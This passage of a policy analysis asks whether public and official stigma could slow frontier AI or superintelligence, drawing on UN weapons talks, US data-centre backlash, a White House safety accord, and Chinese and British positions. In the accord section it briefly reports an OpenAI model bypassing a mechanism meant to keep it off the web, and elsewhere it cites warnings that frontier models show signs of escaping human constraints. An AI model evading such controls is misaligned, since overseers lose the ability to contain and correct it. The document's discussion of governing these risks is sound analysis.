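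Inspectors could find frontier AI training more easily than they could have found Soviet germ weapons, because it takes large data centers full of specialized chips, and satellites can see the buildings and their power lines. But the same building can train a new model or run an old one for customers, much as a laboratory can make either vaccines or anthrax. To tell which it is doing, inspectors would need access to the computers or to records that the owner can't falsify. They would also have to inspect smaller sites over time, because a given capability takes fewer chips as training methods improve. In the stag hunt above, inspection would have to make each government at least two-thirds confident that the other had halted.

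The great powers' absence would also damage a treaty against superintelligence more than it damaged the landmine treaty. If 150 countries that can't build superintelligence signed it, the treaty would still achieve little until the United States and China joined.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main diplomatic effort to limit military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments discuss them under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than a hundred states wanted new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

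Russia objected, and an all-night session ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead asked governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, so any one of them can still block the result, as Saudi Arabia could at the climate conferences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

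The supporters could leave this forum and write their own treaty. Campaigners against landmines did so after the same UN convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, and Canada then invited willing states to Ottawa. The supporters would get clearer rules sooner, but probably without Russia or the United States, which, Bot Mutiny reports, also tried to block binding rules before the conference. States on Russia's borders would then have the same reason to leave the new treaty that five of them had to leave the landmine treaty.

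Hegseth's position is that the law, not a company's terms of service, should determine how the military uses AI. If the United States did join a binding treaty that banned some autonomous weapons, using them would be unlawful, so the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic would no longer cover it.

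## Whether dependence on AI makes stigma impossible in the leading countries

Many Americans dislike the AI industry even as their government comes to depend on it more. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against the industry, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). That same month, Pentagon officials were planning a new command for autonomous weapons.

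Whether dependence on AI makes stigma impossible depends on how far the disapproval has to go and what it targets. It may stay with the public, spread to officials or become law. It may target all AI, the frontier companies, or the building of superintelligence that nobody can control. The table gives a judgment for each combination as of the end of 2026.

| Target | Public disapproval | Official disapproval | Legal restriction |
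|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | US: common, but people keep using it. China: weak | Very unlikely in both | Effectively impossible in both |
| Frontier companies | US: strong, especially over data centers. China: little sign of it | US: growing in Congress and the states, weak in the White House. China: only if the Party leads it | Safety rules likely in both, closure very unlikely in both |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | US: most people oppose building it before it is proven safe. China: no good evidence | Early signs in both | Possible in both, but probably only if they act together |

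The top row is easier to judge than the other two, which are the ones really in dispute. American law defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which covers a bank's fraud filter as well as a chatbot. A government that banned all of that would lose growth, revenue and weapons, and people who dislike AI would lose services they use every day.

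### Can a moral backlash slow AI by itself?

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would set off a backlash that could slow AI more than formal regulation would. He argued that once the public saw AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends, partners and status, and many would move to computer security or games. He thought them especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration and have other well-paid career options. He also expected investors to avoid AI, as some avoid tobacco, along with lawyers, banks and chip suppliers. Laws would then be easier to pass and enforce, he argued, since people would report anyone who broke them.

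Miller's examples included human cloning and chemical weapons. His critics replied that neither offered near-term benefits comparable to those of AI. Cloning promised uncertain gains to a few people, whereas a slightly better language model is immediately useful in much of the economy. AI research is also easier to do in private than research that needs controlled materials or human subjects, and at least one government would probably decide that it needed AI research for its security. Another critic expected public outrage over misuse of ordinary AI, but thought any resulting restrictions would miss the systems that might cause human extinction.

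Miller answered that the huge benefits of general AI were speculative, and that people who despised the technology would stop believing in them. He also said the United States was the only significant developer, so American companies could end the race by stopping. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since made this claim much less true.

So far the evidence on funding is against Miller. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At OpenAI's valuation, raising $30 billion means selling about 2 percent of the company. If stigma halved the valuation, OpenAI would have to sell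 about 4 percent, and its existing owners would surely still accept that. To stop the research, disapproval would have to drive away nearly all investors, not just make capital somewhat more expensive.

Google is a test of the argument about talent, because its employees' disapproval changed the company's conduct for nearly seven years but did not deprive the military of the technology. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025, five months before it signed its agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

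Stigma could still reduce the number of people who enter the field, but there is little sign that it has caused a shortage. When Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, it was bidding against other AI companies rather than against more respectable careers. A company that can automate more of its research also depends less on recruits.

Miller was closer to the truth about suppliers, though he was thinking of banks and chipmakers. The suppliers that have refused are local governments, which control the land and permits for data centers.

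### American voters and data centers

In a Pew poll cited in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, half of Americans said that AI worried them more than it excited them. Gallup found that 22 percent of Gen Z were excited about it. Axios also describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics. Her case illustrates why disapproval may not reduce sales. Unlike an ashamed smoker, who can benefit from quitting, a student who gives up AI alone may only fall behind the others.

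Opponents blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to a CNBC count reported by Axios. That is about 18 percent of the $840 billion a year that Furman found companies were spending on data centers in 2026. The comparison probably overstates the damage, since many of the projects would have taken years to build and some were only delayed. In one Missouri city, voters removed half the council over a $6 billion data center, and opponents then blocked the project.

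The November ballot measures continued this trend. Afterward, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Miller's critic was right that people object mostly to ordinary harms, such as higher electricity bills, but such bans would still slow frontier AI because frontier companies need those data centers.

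However, voters who want cheaper electricity may be satisfied if they get it. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* notes that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia by promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for power, and that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, campaigned on taxing them more. Those policies keep the industry and increase the state's income from it. Companies can also build where they are still welcome, including abroad.

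Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The poll is compatible with both views. A voter may call several issues major and still vote for her usual party, so the poll is better evidence that people were paying attention to AI than that they switched parties because of it.

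Campaign money is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Political groups concerned about AI's risks or the industry's power spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by industry-friendly groups. Gage reports that two of the critical groups targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Many of them might have lost anyway in such a lopsided election, but politicians will probably be less afraid of the industry's money next time.

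### From hearings to a law

Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects hearings and subpoenas on the export of chips to China, the military's ties with frontier companies, and how those companies test their models. It thinks lawmakers may also ask about companies' donations to the White House ballroom. Such hearings would express official disapproval even if no law followed, and they would keep the subject in the news.

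Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, which could require up to 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, so his consent is close to essential. Hashim thinks the Republicans' midterm defeat and growing public concern might persuade Trump to sign, but admits that nothing about him is certain.

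An approval law wouldn't require anyone to consider the companies disreputable. Drug makers need approval before they sell a new medicine, and approval helps them because patients trust the product. A government that depends on AI could accept such a law as long as most models eventually passed. The election has also disrupted Republican plans to override state AI laws, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026), so states can keep adding rules.

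### Executives who say they want to slow down

Leaders of AI companies discuss the danger of their products more openly than cigarette executives did. In 1994 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the AI industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, according to Basu, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems keep designing more capable successors.

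These statements help campaigners, who don't have to prove that the danger is worth taking seriously when the people building AI say so themselves. But the statements have also let executives appear responsible while continuing to build it. Altman himself has dismissed some of Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing".

Each company would lose ground by slowing down alone, so those that sincerely want to slow down need an agreement. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety. Part of the industry was thus asking officials to make restraint easier, unlike in Lindblom's account, where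 officials hold back because they fear what business will do.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has responded to these pressures mainly by letting the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

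*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four recommendations. Companies should track dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and block cyberattacks by their models. A dedicated team should run these controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the work. Several of the companies' practices already matched these recommendations. Such practices can fail, as when one of OpenAI's models, by the company's own account, bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

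On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. Each company must have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), but there are no penalties for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

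The accord gives the companies a recognised place in making the rules, which campaigners would want to take away. Under the tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should refuse partnerships of this kind with cigarette makers. Each AI company will also choose its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid offending the company.

Still, an auditor's report could seriously damage the industry's reputation if it became public. A broken promise can be easier to condemn than a risk few people understand. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and state officials. The accord also refers to possible future laws or regulations, and Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start".

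The administration isn't united either. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, lead the AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. A campaign could therefore find allies inside the government before changing the president's mind.

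### When every AI is "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Politico described this as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term also covers simple systems such as a federal agency's spam filter. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

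The government's renaming matters for a taboo because people have to recognise the forbidden act before they can condemn it. Campaigners who call for a ban on superintelligence don't mean today's products, but in the government's new vocabulary their demand would cover everything from weather models to navigation software. Officials who worry about uncontrolled superintelligence also lose the usual word for it. In 1953 Dulles wanted to break down the distinction between atomic and other weapons, which he considered false, because the nuclear taboo depended on it. The renaming could have a similar effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

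The government is now attaching the name "superintelligence" to products that used to sound harmless. This could also backfire, because most Americans don't want superintelligence built soon. Trump himself has said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

So far the order has changed little outside the federal government. Giella reports that several agencies still use both terms, and that Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve the new term for models at or near real superintelligence. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing law keeps its old wording for now. But Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser had until 28 November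 to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress adopted the broad meaning, anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would have to define the term again.

### What China's leaders could condemn

Chinese citizens can't vote against a data center, and the press doesn't campaign against industries that the Communist Party favors, so stigma in China would probably have to begin with the leadership. Chinese people also seem to like AI more than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller.

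*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life.

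An essay in *Qiushi* makes it safer for officials to raise the subject, and they may treat it as guidance, but it isn't a decision to stop anything. Warnings about AI also support China's case for a larger role in writing international rules. The planning agency that promised safety standards also coordinates the plan to spread AI through the economy. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and some local governments have cut electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips.

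China's Communist Party has destroyed a profitable industry before. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, because it thought the business was burdening families. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people and lost about 90 percent of its market value. This is good evidence that fear of lost growth constrains China's leaders less than Block's theory of investors would suggest. But restricting AI could give the United States an advantage, which closing tutoring companies did not.

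Human gene editing is closer to the narrow target in the table's last row. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui, the scientist who had made the first gene-edited babies. China later wrote a ban on implanting edited embryos into its criminal law but continued to support other genetic research. China's leaders could likewise condemn uncontrolled superintelligence while promoting the rest of AI. But they had much less to lose from the embryo ban, because gene-edited babies were never part of a plan for economic growth or defence.

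A joint ban might also suit China if its companies are behind, because it would keep an American company from reaching superintelligence first. American officials may distrust Chinese warnings for this reason. But self-interest doesn't make the warnings insincere, and a government that gains from an agreement has more reason to keep it.

### Britain

Britain depends on AI that others control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain over several years, a total equal to about 1 percent of one year's GDP. Three months later the United States suspended work on the accompanying technology agreement, partly to press Britain over its tax on large digital companies. British ministers have therefore recently seen how a dispute over another issue can put AI investment at risk.

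That December more than a hundred British parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The government had promised such legislation in 2024 but had not introduced a bill. It has to worry about how both the companies and the American government would react, so restricting the companies could harm it more than their share of the economy suggests.

Condemning superintelligence would be much easier for Britain, because it isn't leading a national project to build it. Like the countries without coal plants that joined the coal alliance, Britain could sign early and give up little. Its signature would matter more than most because some of the relevant researchers work in London, but Google could move them. Dependence therefore hasn't made stigma impossible in Britain, though British disapproval alone would do little to stop superintelligence.

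### A taboo on superintelligence alone

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement that takes the narrow approach, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the main frontier companies didn't sign.

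In a poll that the institute published at the time, 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute is an advocacy group, so its poll deserves some caution, and the figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. But very few respondents favoured the fast, lightly regulated development that was under way. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella reports.

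A narrow taboo would leave governments most of what they now get from AI. Companies could keep selling existing models, counties could keep taxing servers, and armies could keep their drones and software for analysing intelligence. In the earlier rule, *R* and *G* would include only the revenue and growth that superintelligence would have added. *S* would be small if rivals observed the same ban, but very large if one broke it and succeeded in building superintelligence.

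The revenue would not be entirely safe, however, because share prices include profits that investors expect from future systems. In the earlier example, investors require an 8 percent return and expect profits to grow by 5 percent a year, so shares sell for 33 times next year's payout. If a ban on superintelligence lowered expected growth to 4 percent, the shares would sell for 25 times the payout (1 ÷ 0.04), a quarter less, and California would collect less tax on gains. But if investors had also feared a 1 percent chance each year that the government would close the whole business, and the ban removed that fear, the price would be 25 times the payout both before and after the ban. Companies might therefore accept a taboo on superintelligence if they thought it would protect them from a broader one.

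A more serious objection is that the same companies, chips and research serve both permitted AI and superintelligence. A model that writes better software is worth more to customers and is also better at improving AI. A company can reach superintelligence through a series of ordinary product releases, without ever announcing that it has started to build it. If so, governments would have to restrict the frontier companies' normal work to enforce the taboo, and would suffer most of the losses they hoped to avoid.

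Such a line is sometimes possible even when the permitted and forbidden uses share the same tools. Doctors use gene editing to treat patients, but most countries with rules on the matter forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That line has largely held because starting a pregnancy is a distinct act. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling made a related argument about war, that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leaves each side to wonder how much, where and against whom.

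A taboo on superintelligence needs a similarly clear act to forbid. One candidate is letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, which Wang thinks people couldn't control. But if a company may use AI for some of its research, its rivals and inspectors have to judge how much of the human approval is real, and a rule that permits "some gas" has the same problem.

Another candidate is training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Inspectors could measure that more easily, but the limit would soon be out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of about 23 within three years to prohibit models of the same ability. By then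 it would also apply to many smaller companies with ordinary products, and each reduction would give them a new reason to oppose it.

Every government and company that builds superintelligence will say that its own system is under control, so a taboo on only "uncontrolled" superintelligence might not restrain any of them. The 2025 statement avoids this problem by forbidding all superintelligence first and putting the burden of proof on those who want to build it. Under that rule, an American or Chinese company would have to convince scientists with no stake in the project before going ahead, even if its own engineers were already confident.
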